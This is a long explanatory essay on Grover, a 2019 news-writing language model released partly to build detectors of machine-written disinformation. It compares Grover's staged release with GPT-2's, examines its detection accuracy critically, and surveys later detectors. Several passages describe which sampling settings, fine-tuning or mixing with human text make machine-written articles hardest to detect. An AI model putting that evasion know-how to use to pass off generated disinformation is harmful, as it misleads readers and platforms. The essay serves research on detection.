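# Grover and the case for releasing a fake-news generator to build its detector

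## What Grover was and how it and GPT-2 were released

Grover is a language model that writes news articles and, after some further training, can tell its own articles from those of human journalists. Seven researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, presented it in May 2019 in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). They built it to study a threat that hardly existed yet. They called the threat neural fake news, meaning deceptive articles that a language model writes in the style of real news.

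Research of this kind is dual-use, a term that *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) uses for a system developed for one purpose that can also serve another. The paper's main example is GPT-2, a general text generator that the research laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019, and it also lists Grover.

Both systems are language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far (strictly, each next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole document of N tokens is the product of these steps:

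p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

The program writes by drawing a token from the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and retrain the model without the developer, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The dispute over releasing GPT-2 and Grover was mostly about their weights.

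The Grover team used threat modelling, a method from computer security that involves working out an attack from the attacker's point of view and then looking for ways to stop it. Zellers and colleagues describe a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants fake stories that are viral or persuasive and that look real to readers and to any automatic filter. The verifier must sort real stories from fake ones, and can learn from unlimited real news but only a few fakes from any one adversary. This matches the situation of a platform that shuts down an account, since it can use the account's old articles as training examples but has none from new accounts.

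Grover can both generate fake news and detect it. In the paper's main test, it detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, and the team concluded from this that releasing generators "is critical". They argued that if developers kept their generators private, defenders would have "little recourse against adversarial attacks". When the paper appeared, OpenAI was still withholding the two largest versions of GPT-2 from the public.

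### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. Someone who wants a particular article can write the opening, but this gives only loose control over the rest and leaves a human-written beginning in the text. Zellers and colleagues reasoned that a propagandist would want more control, so they treated an article as five fields: the domain (the website that publishes it, which also indicates a house style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Grover learns the joint probability of all five.

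A language model writes from left to right, so if the headline always precedes the body in training, the model never learns to write a headline for a finished body. Training on every possible order would fix this, but five fields have 5! = 120 orders. Instead, the team randomly split each training article's fields into two groups, sorted each group into a standard order, and trained the model to predict the first group followed by the second. That leaves at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and any field can still come last. They also dropped single fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model would learn to handle missing information. Special markers open and close each field. A user supplies some fields, the program adds the opening marker of the field the user wants, and Grover writes until it produces the closing marker.

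The paper's worked example is an anti-vaccine article. The adversary enters a domain, a date and a headline, and leaves the authors field blank. Grover generates the body from these three entries, then uses all four fields to generate a fictitious author. Finally, it removes the adversary's headline and generates a more realistic one from the domain, date, author and body.

The team trained Grover in three sizes, each with the same architecture as a version of GPT-2. Grover-Base has 124 million parameters (weights), Grover-Large has 355 million and Grover-Mega has 1.5 billion. Early documents from both teams give 117 and 345 million for the two smaller sizes, but the models are the same.

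No large collection of news articles with their metadata existed, so the team built RealNews, which holds 120 gigabytes of text from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. They extracted it from pages gathered between December 2016 and March 2019 by Common Crawl, a public web archive, and kept articles from April 2019 for testing. GPT-2, by comparison, was trained on 40 gigabytes of general web text.

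Training on news made a large difference to how well Grover predicted news articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On the April 2019 articles, both smaller Grover models scored more than five points lower than the GPT-2 models of the same size. Supplying the metadata lowered perplexity by another 0.6 to 0.9 points, and Grover-Mega reached 8.7. The team suggested that GPT-2 did worse because its training text included much that was not news, so the gap does not show that Grover was better at writing in general.

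### How readers rated its articles

To find out whether people would accept Grover's output, Zellers and colleagues compared 100 articles of each of four kinds. Two were human-written news from outlets such as Reuters and the Guardian, and Grover's versions of the same stories, written from the same metadata. The other two were human-written propaganda from five sites, including Infowars and Natural News, and Grover's rewrites of it, with a new body generated from the original metadata and then a new headline. Grover-Mega wrote all the machine articles using nucleus sampling, which chooses each word from the most probable words that together hold a set share of the probability, here 96%. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each article from 1 to 3 on style, whether the content made sense, and overall trustworthiness.

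Grover's rewriting raised propaganda's average trustworthiness rating from 2.19 to 2.42, a statistically significant difference. The often-repeated claim that people trust Grover's disinformation more than disinformation written by humans comes from this result. For ordinary news, however, Grover's articles scored lower than those by human journalists.

The result is also narrower than the word "trustworthy" suggests. Raters answered whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. Nobody asked them whether they believed its claims, or gave them time and reason to check. That wording encourages raters to judge tone more than truth. In one pair of articles from the paper's appendix, a Natural News piece against fluoride in drinking water scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, written in the style of the Huffington Post, scored 2.7, although it warns readers about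 a "fluoride vaccine" that does not exist. The original was shrill and carried an advertisement for mouthwash, while Grover's version had the calm tone of a mainstream outlet. A propagandist would certainly find that useful, but the experiment did not test whether it changes what anyone believes.

OpenAI nonetheless cited the finding in its August 2019 progress report on GPT-2, along with a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University. In that study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles beforehand. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

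### The two releases by date

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. The post listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI at first released only the smallest model, some code for generating text and a technical paper, withholding the larger models, the training code and the training data. The post gave no timetable for releasing the rest, but OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

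MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its February stance in May and adopted what it called a staged release. OpenAI said this plan, which people now associate with GPT-2, meant gradually publishing a family of models, with time after each step to study how the models behave and what people do with them. Leins and colleagues attribute the change to a backlash among researchers, some of whom had dismissed the February decision as a bid for publicity.

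Along with the second model, OpenAI published a dataset in May of sample outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 texts for each combination of model and sampling setting. Anyone building a detector therefore had plenty of text from the largest model six months before they could download its weights.

OpenAI also shared the models it was withholding from the public with outside researchers under legal agreements, and by August it had four such partners. Cornell studied how readily people believe the output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples.

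The Cornell group asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI gave the small increase between the last two as a reason for the final release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates that release to 5 November.

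Grover's release began and ended inside this timetable.

| 2019 | GPT-2 | Grover |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI announces the model and publishes the 124-million version | |
| May | OpenAI publishes the 355-million version and the sample outputs, and offers the larger models to partners | The team posts its paper, promising the two smaller models to everyone and the largest to researchers who apply |
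| June | | The team publishes its code and the two smaller models |
| August | OpenAI publishes the 774-million version | |
| September | | The team opens the 1.5-billion version to everyone (17 September) |
| November | OpenAI publishes the 1.5-billion version (5 November) | |

News coverage at the time contrasted the two teams. In June, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire wrote that the Grover researchers had made their generator "open to the public", while OpenAI had "refused to release" GPT-2. Anyone could use Grover's online demonstration to generate an article from a headline. GeekWire's reporter tried it with a headline about Microsoft buying Nintendo and found the result eerily realistic. But the largest Grover model's weights were not open to the public. From June until OpenAI's next release in August, the public could download the same two sizes of Grover and GPT-2, and both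 teams reserved the 1.5-billion-parameter version for people they had approved.

Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's first author, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired the decision to give Grover-Mega to researchers. In August, OpenAI named the Grover team and Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, as two groups that had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". Later accounts tend to leave out Grover's staged release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, present Grover as a leading case of the argument for disclosure, but they also record that researchers at first had to email the team for the larger weights.

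One real difference between the two releases was speed. Grover-Mega was openly downloadable less than four months after its paper came out, while the largest GPT-2 took almost nine months. Grover-Mega was therefore publicly available seven weeks before the largest GPT-2, although OpenAI had announced its model first.

The releases differed more in access. Over 30 research teams applied for Grover-Mega and received it, while OpenAI had four partners. Zellers complained that OpenAI had demonstrated its best model to journalists but initially demonstrated a weaker one to researchers who wanted to work on defences. He was hardly satisfied with his own arrangement either, because his team spent a lot of time checking every applicant by hand and had written the rules without consulting anyone. After September, researchers still had to apply for the RealNews dataset.

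The teams also gave different reasons at first. OpenAI held its models back because of what others might do with them, while the Grover team shared its models because defenders needed them. By the autumn their positions were closer. When the Grover team opened its largest model to everyone, it argued that this could do little harm, since months had passed and other developers had published large models. In November, OpenAI said it was publishing the full GPT-2 "to facilitate detection" of the model's output, which had been the Grover team's argument in May.

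## How Grover detects its own articles, and how strong the evidence is

The team needed to add very little to Grover to turn it into a detector. At each token of an article, Grover computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It normally uses these numbers to predict the next token. For detection, the team placed a special marker token at the end of the article, where the hidden state can draw on everything before it. They then fed that final hidden state, h, into a new linear layer, which turns it into two scores:

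(s_human, s_machine) = W·h + b

The higher score decides the label. Training sets W and b and also adjusts the rest of the model.

The team trained the detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles. The human articles were all from April 2019, after Grover's own training data ended. Grover wrote the body of each machine article from the headline and other metadata of a real April story. The team used another 2,000 articles to choose settings and 8,000 to test the detector, both sets split evenly between human and machine articles.

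The detector and the generator came from the same training run. The generator is Grover-Mega after all 800,000 training steps, and the detector started from a copy saved at step 700,000. The team wanted to imitate a defender who lacks the attacker's exact model, and described the overlap between the two as minimal. A reviewer of Zellers and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, found that description unclear. It also seems generous, because the two models share the first seven-eighths of their training. A real defender might have to train a similar model from scratch or use another developer's. The team did not test a separately trained model of the same size, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of Grover's success comes from being the same kind of model as the generator and how much from being almost the same model.

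### What the accuracy figures compare

The paper reports two kinds of accuracy. In the unpaired test, the detector labels individual articles as human or machine. In the paired test, it receives a real article and a machine-written one with the same metadata, and only has to give the machine-written one the higher machine score. The paired test is easier. In the conference version, Zellers and colleagues report that Grover-Mega's accuracy on its own articles is 97.4% paired and 92.0% unpaired. The unpaired figure is more useful because a platform checking uploads would rarely have the matching real article.

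The rivals included GPT-2 and BERT, a Google language model that reads the words on both sides of each position, so it is usually better at classifying text. For each pairing of detector and generator, the team tried six settings of nucleus sampling and reported accuracy at the setting that was hardest for that detector. These are the main unpaired results from the final version of the paper for detecting Grover-Mega's articles, where guessing would score 50%.

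| Detector | Parameters | Unpaired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% |

The paper's abstract reports 92% accuracy for Grover and 73% for the "best current discriminators". The 73% is from BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, while the Grover model has 1.5 billion. BERT-Large scored 73.1% in the first version's table, and the conference version repeats that score. In the final version, BERT-Large's score fell to 68.0% and GPT-2 became the best rival at 70.1%, but the abstract still gives 73%.

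At the middle size, where the models are comparable, Grover leads GPT-2 by 9.4 points and BERT-Large by 11.5. Grover-Mega scores another 12.1 points above Grover-Large, so more than half of its lead over the best rival disappears when the models are the same size. The team tested no rival at Grover-Mega's size of 1.5 billion parameters. The obvious candidate, the largest GPT-2, was not yet public when they wrote the first version of the paper.

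The remaining lead is still substantial, because with 8,000 test articles, random variation in which articles are sampled typically shifts a score by about half a point. Grover-Base also scored slightly higher than GPT-2 and BERT-Large models nearly three times its size. In the conference version, though, it led rivals of its own size by only three to four points. BERT-Large's score also dropped five points between versions, which suggests that the results depend on details of the set-up as well as on the choice of model.

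The reason for Grover's lead is also unclear. Grover might beat GPT-2 because it had trained on news. The team gave BERT 50,000 steps of extra training on their news collection and extended it to handle articles as long as Grover's. BERT still did worse, which counts against familiarity with news as the whole explanation. But BERT also differs from Grover in other ways, most importantly in not processing text from left to right. Another reviewer of the paper wrote that the result had less to do with Grover than with the proverb "it takes a thief to catch a thief". The reviewer expected a GPT-2 model trained on the same news to be better at detecting its own articles than Grover, and pointed out that the team had tested the general idea only on Grover.

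### Smaller detectors and fewer examples

In arguing for release, the team wrote that Grover is an effective detector "even when the generator is much larger". The table offers limited support for this. Grover-Large has less than a quarter of Grover-Mega's parameters and mislabelled about one article in five. Grover-Base has about a twelfth of Mega's parameters and mislabelled 28.7%. Both did clearly better than guessing, but a platform could hardly act on labels that are wrong that often. This had some practical importance in the summer of 2019, when only the two smaller models were open to everyone.

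In the conference version, accuracy was above 98% when the detector was larger than the generator. A defender with a bigger model than the attacker's would therefore detect fake articles reliably, at least if both models were versions of Grover.

In the main test, the defender also has the advantage of 5,000 example articles from the generator it has to catch. Under the paper's own threat model, it would have only a few fakes from any one adversary. Zellers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the adversary writes with Grover-Mega at a sampling setting the defender does not know. The defender has only a small number, x, of the adversary's articles, and fills the other 5,000 − x places in its training set with articles from a smaller Grover, written at sampling settings chosen at random between p = 0.9 and p = 1.

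The detector was about 78% accurate when trained on 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega and the rest from Grover-Large. Without the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. As the share of Grover-Mega articles rose, accuracy approached the 92% of the main test, and the team later reached 98% with still more examples. This is probably why Zellers gave a range of 92–97% in The Gradient and added that the figure depended on assumptions about the adversary.

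The experiment is the paper's best evidence that access to a generator helps defenders, because they can use it to produce as many training examples as they need. It also shows that they don't need the attacker's own generator. But the substitute examples came from a similar model that the same team had trained on the same articles with the same design. Articles from an unrelated model would be harder to detect. The defender in the paper's threat model could expect accuracy closer to 78% than to 92%.

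### Why machine text is detectable

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's success to two kinds of traces that a generator can leave. The first appears when the generator samples from its full range of probabilities. In training, a language model predicts the next word of human-written text. When it generates, it continues its own text, which may contain oddities that were not in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

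The team measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Perplexity was higher for text Grover sampled without truncation than for human text, and the gap widened as the articles went on. The team concluded that the generator drifts further from human language as it writes.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) casts some doubt on this account. The researchers had a language model continue passages of real text and passages of its own, and compared the quality of the continuations. If errors built up, the advantage of a real opening should grow with its length. But for openings of 20 to 60 words, the ratio between the two quality scores stayed between 0.99 and 1.01. The researchers concluded that exposure bias exists but has a limited effect that does not seem to grow. Their model was trained on Wikipedia, and Grover's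 articles ran to as many as 1,024 tokens, so drift could still matter over a whole article.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, gives a simpler explanation for odd words. It attributes them to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up too often. Either explanation would make text sampled without truncating this tail detectable.

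Nucleus sampling removes the tail by drawing only from the nucleus, the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. This avoids many strange words but leaves the second trace, because human writers sometimes use words from the tail. Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023) note in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting off everything below a threshold necessarily excludes some words that real text would contain. The absence of such words can therefore suggest that a machine wrote the article.

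A short calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose each token a human writes has probability p of falling inside the model's nucleus, independently of the others. The probability that a text of n tokens stays inside it throughout is

pⁿ

At p = 0.96, a 100-token text sampled without truncation has about a 1.7% chance (0.96¹⁰⁰) of staying entirely inside the nucleus. For 500 tokens, the length of a short news article, the chance is roughly one in 700 million. An article that Grover writes at this setting always stays inside the nucleus.

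These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) defines the nucleus as holding at least p of the probability, and it often holds more. If "States" has a 99% probability after "United", for example, that word alone forms the nucleus, which then holds 99%. So pⁿ is a lower limit on how often human text would stay inside the nucleus, provided the model's probabilities match how people write. If the nucleus held 98% on average, a human text of 100 tokens would stay inside it about 13% of the time, and one of 500 tokens about once in 24,000. The test would then be weak for a social media post but still very strong for an article.

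Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence on length in an independent experiment, reported in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They trained BERT to recognise text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, accuracy rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens. They also compared sampling methods on 192-token excerpts that began with one human-written word. BERT's accuracy was 88% when the generator chose only among the 40 most probable tokens, 81% with nucleus sampling and 79% with no truncation. Even a detector unrelated to the generator can therefore easily recognise text sampled with a fixed cutoff of 40 tokens, but nucleus sampling leaves it much less evidence to use.

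### The hardest setting, and why a similar model helps

An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to balance the two traces, because text generated with p at 1 contains too many odd words and text generated with p well below 0.9 is conspicuously predictable. In the final version of the paper, Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest at about p = 0.94 to 0.98. In the conference version, they start the range at 0.92 and say that the exact point depends on the detector.

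The team uses that dependence to explain Grover's lead. The generator recalculates the nucleus at every step from its own probabilities. A detector with similar probabilities can estimate roughly where the cutoff fell, and so can detect that no words beyond it ever appear. A detector with different probabilities would put the cutoff elsewhere, so some of the generator's words would seem to come from the tail, and the missing tail would be harder to detect. The team found some support for this in BERT-Large's results. Its accuracy was lowest at a p considerably below the one where Grover-Large's was lowest, so cutting more of the tail apparently gave BERT little additional evidence.

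This hypothesis is plausible, but Zellers and colleagues did not test it directly, and wrote only that Grover "might be" best at catching Grover for this reason. One of the reviewers objected that the analysis doesn't really explain how the detector recognises truncated text, and the arithmetic above supports the objection. Anyone with the generator's exact weights, the metadata the attacker entered and the value of p could check, token by token, whether an article ever leaves the nucleus. For articles of several hundred tokens, that check should be almost perfect. Grover-Mega's detector started from nearly the same weights but was wrong 8.4% of the time, so it must have used the missing tail only in part, or relied on other cues as well.

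Cues of this sort can also disappear when the attacker changes a setting. Dubois and colleagues generated text with a much newer model, Meta's Llama 3.2, under 37 sampling configurations. A classifier trained on nucleus-sampled text was right 93% of the time on similar text, but only 65% of the time when the generator used a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. Training on a mixture of configurations raised accuracy to at least 95% on all of them. When the researchers then replaced the human-written part of the test with news articles from another source, accuracy fell to 72%. Grover's human-written articles all came from one collection, for both training and testing, so its 91.6% accuracy does not measure how well it would classify articles from an unfamiliar outlet.

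### What 92% would mean on a platform

In the team's test, half of the articles were machine-written. On a real platform in 2019 the share would have been far lower, so at the same error rates, more of the articles the detector flagged would have been written by people.

Take an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose 1 article in 100 is machine-written and the detector makes 8.4% errors in both directions, meaning that it misses 8.4% of machine articles and wrongly flags 8.4% of human ones. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so the even split is an assumption, though Ippolito and colleagues did find about as many false alarms as misses for nucleus-sampled text. Of 10,000 articles, 100 are then machine-written and 9,900 are human. The detector correctly flags about 92 of the 100, but it also flags about 832 of the 9,900. The share of flags that are right is

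92 / (92 + 832) ≈ 0.10

So only about one in ten flagged articles would be machine-written. If only 1 in 1,000 of all articles were machine-written, that share would fall to about one in ninety. A platform could require a higher machine score before flagging an article, which would reduce false alarms but miss more machine-written articles. But for even half the flags to be right in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.4% to about 0.9%, with the detector still catching as many machine-written articles.

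Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles at upload, much as YouTube scans videos, using several generators as detectors alongside simpler models that look for human-written disinformation. They did not propose automatic removal, and wrote that humans must stay involved because the system might flag real news as machine-generated and might have unwanted social biases. The project page, *Grover* (2019), says that the model "is not a panacea", that its accuracy might drop in practice, and that false positives and false negatives both have serious consequences.

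Human review would not be a simple fix either. When Ippolito and colleagues asked crowd workers to tell GPT-2's text from human text, the workers scored around 50% even on the longest excerpts. University students who had first worked through ten examples together reached 77% on nucleus-sampled text, still below BERT's 81%. So a moderator who only rereads a flagged article would often be less reliable than the detector, and would need to check the article's sources and claims instead.

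## Whether a detector needs the generator's weights

The case for releasing Grover assumed that defenders need the generator. But the team's best detector had nearly the same weights as the generator and learned from thousands of its articles, so the experiments do not show whether a defender needs the weights or the articles.

A developer can give defenders the model's weights, which let them see the probability the model assigns to each word and retrain it as a detector. The developer can instead publish a fixed collection of texts the model has written, or host the model on its own servers and let people send it prompts. Users of a hosted model can collect whatever kinds of text they like, but they cannot inspect the model and can retrain it only if the developer allows it.

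With GPT-2, OpenAI published samples, released the weights in stages, and gave some partners a secure interface for sampling from the larger models, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Zellers argued in The Gradient that such an interface would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research into defences.

### OpenAI's test with a different kind of model

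Solaiman and colleagues built several detectors for GPT-2's text. The simplest needed only samples of that text. It counted words and pairs of words and fed the counts into a basic statistical classifier. On text from the largest GPT-2, it was 74% accurate when the generator sampled from all the words it could produce, and 93% accurate when the generator sampled from only the 40 most probable.

Another detector used the weights of the largest GPT-2 without further training. It added up the probability GPT-2 gave to a whole text and compared the total with a threshold. On text from the 40-word setting, it was only 83% to 85% accurate, which was less accurate than counting words. But the weights can also be used to check much that the total doesn't show, such as whether any word falls outside GPT-2's 40 most probable.

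OpenAI built its best detector of GPT-2 text from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in blanks and does not generate text. RoBERTa shares neither GPT-2's architecture nor its way of splitting text into tokens. Fine-tuned on GPT-2's samples, it recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It consistently beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2 itself. Solaiman and colleagues called their findings "in part contrary" to Grover's, and suggested that reading a text in both directions gives a detector an advantage. Although OpenAI had GPT-2's weights, anyone with enough samples could have trained the same detector.

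The two experiments differ too much for either to refute the other. The Grover team tested news articles with their metadata, while OpenAI used general web text. RoBERTa was also trained on different data from BERT, which Grover had beaten. The larger RoBERTa has only 356 million parameters, so the equal-size comparison did not include a detector built from the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which would be the counterpart of Grover-Mega. OpenAI's result does show that the best detector of a generator's text is not always the generator itself.

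A detector's accuracy also depends on the samples used to train it. A RoBERTa detector trained on nucleus-sampled text from the smallest GPT-2 was 99.3% accurate on that model's text but only 79.3% accurate on the largest model's. When trained on the largest model's text, it was about 96% accurate on both. Sampling settings mattered even more. Detectors trained only on text in which each word was drawn from the 40 most likely did no better than guessing on text sampled without a cutoff. Defenders therefore need varied output from the strongest generators, which supports part of the Grover team's case. But a developer can supply that output without releasing the weights, as OpenAI began to do in May 2019.

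### Using another model's weights

If a defender has neither the generator's weights nor any samples, some other model might take the generator's place. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested this with 23 detecting models and 15 generators. They took a text x, made k slightly altered copies x̃ᵢ by having a separate model replace short stretches of it, and calculated

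d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) · Σᵢ log p(x̃ᵢ)

where p is the probability under the detecting model. A generator favours wording that it considers probable, so most changes to its text lower the probability and d is large. Changes to human writing usually make less difference. The method requires the weights of some language model, but not those of the generator.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On average, generators still detected their own text slightly better than other models did. But OPT-125M, a small model from Facebook, came within 0.07 of the generators' own scores, and some partly trained copies of another small model came within 0.05. On text from ChatGPT, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI had, OPT-125M scored 0.81, while an OPT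 model more than 50 times larger scored 0.58.

Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to the range of text to which each model gives high probabilities. Large models fit human writing closely, so they give it high probabilities too, and they tend to recognise text only from generators at least as large as themselves. Small and partly trained models give high probabilities to text from a wider range of generators. Similarity to the generator still helped slightly. On text from the largest OPT model, that model scored 0.91, its smaller relatives 0.87 to 0.89, and a GPT-2 model of OPT-125M's size 0.84. This small gain fits the Grover team's idea that a detector benefits from having probabilities like the generator's. The texts were encyclopedia passages and stories rather than news, and an AUC of 0.81 is too low for a platform to rely on.

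### Whether Grover could catch other generators

Zellers reported in The Gradient that Grover flagged 96% of news articles written by GPT-2 without having trained on any of them. This zero-shot detection required no access to GPT-2 beyond the articles.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They then submitted the output to Grover's public web demonstration. They had GPT-2's weights but could use Grover's detector only through the website, so they could not retrain it. The detector was much less accurate on this output than on ordinary GPT-2 text.

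The researchers called the results initial and the sample small, at about 50 prompted texts from each model. Fine-tuning had also shifted the output from general web prose to manifestos, so the unfamiliar subject may account for some of the drop. Accuracy also fell, to 76%, when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection.

The Middlebury team still saw a use for Grover because it labelled almost all human texts correctly. They argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network, experts would have reason to suspect a language model. This inference holds only if the detector flags far fewer than one percent of similar posts by humans, which a small sample cannot establish.

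In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) queried Grover's web interface, retrained a copy of Grover-Mega from weights the Grover team had provided, and tested both on OpenAI's published samples from the largest GPT-2. The web version caught 98% of these samples and was 90% accurate overall. But it caught only 20% of articles in which a human had written the first four-fifths and a smaller GPT-2 the rest, and 1% when GPT-2 had added only about a sentence. The retrained copy caught at least 95% in both cases. Retraining required the detector's weights and examples of the attacker's articles, but not the weights of the attacker's generator.

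### Provenance and truth

These tests concern provenance (who or what wrote a text), which doesn't determine whether the text is true. Schuster and colleagues' main experiments tested whether Grover could learn to recognise falsehood instead.

In one experiment, Grover's generator added answers to questions about CNN articles. The researchers discarded the nonsensical answers, labelled the rest true or false, and retrained Grover-Mega to tell them apart. It was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%. Of two volunteers who tried the same task, the one who could look things up did much better than Grover, and the one who could not did slightly worse.

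The other experiment reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding and removing words such as "not", using GPT-2 to help choose where additions would look natural. Grover-Mega's accuracy was 53% when an article had two changes and 65% when it had six or ten. Journalists had still written almost every word, so a provenance detector that labeled these false articles human-written would have been correct.

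Schuster and colleagues concluded that a language model writes in much the same style whether its claims are true or false, so a detector cannot use style to identify the false ones. Zellers and colleagues had studied articles invented entirely by a machine, for which machine authorship is a reasonable warning sign. That sign becomes less useful as honest writers adopt the same tools. But this criticism also supports releasing Grover, because Schuster and colleagues needed its weights to show that even a retrained Grover-Mega failed. With access only to the web demonstration, they could not have ruled out that training would fix the problem.

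In *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) used Grover to generate half of a collection of about 128,000 articles, then built a detector that checks whether an article agrees with its pictures and captions. They chose this approach partly because defenders often do not know which model an attacker is using.

### Detecting text from closed models

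Companies sell detectors for text from the leading closed models, whose weights have never been publicly released. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two of these detectors. GPTZero is a neural classifier trained on large collections of human text and output from many models. Pangram is trained on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones, so it has to learn differences in writing rather than in subject. Hosted access to the generators is enough to produce the machine-written training text for both detectors.

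Recent tests suggest that such detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports the largest of these tests on news, which used Washington Post articles published from 2012 to 2017, before any GPT model existed. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) covers a smaller mixture of research abstracts, encyclopedia pages, Reddit posts and news. The research group Epoch AI tested blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and The Decoder reported the results. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares Pangram with general-purpose models simply asked who had written a text.

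| Test | Human-written texts | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Echoes of Automation* | About 17,000 news articles | Binoculars 0.04%, GPTZero 0.12%, Fast-DetectGPT 2.97% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 mixed texts | Pangram and GPTZero 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram and GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 3.8% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | Pangram 0%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 0.01% |

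In *Synthetic Sources*, Pangram and GPTZero also caught all 200 texts from recent models, and in Epoch AI's test no detector missed more than 0.7% of plainly prompted machine text. Nobody had tried to disguise the machine text in these tests, and detection rates fall when someone does. Zero false alarms on only 200 human texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

A lower false-alarm rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable on a platform. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector catches 97 of them and wrongly flags 0.12% of the human-written ones. It then raises about 12 false alarms, and nearly nine in ten of its flags are right, compared with one in ten at Grover's error rate.

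Newer articles are harder to judge because nobody knows for sure who wrote them. On 1,000 recent news articles, the general-purpose models flagged 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Some of these may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed. Pangram is an imperfect standard, and one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a similar comparison of commercial detectors, in which GPTZero considered 108 of 500 newspaper articles human, although an earlier version of Pangram had labelled all 500 AI-written.

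Using only hosted access, Desai and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess stories by both models, and found little sign that either was better at recognising its own. On a smaller set of documents, the best closed model judged who had written the prose with 94% accuracy, compared with 83% for the best model with public weights. A defender in late 2026 therefore gains more from querying a strong closed model than from downloading a weaker one.

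### Keeping a detector up to date

Detectors that learn from samples can go out of date quickly. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on the rewrites, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts.

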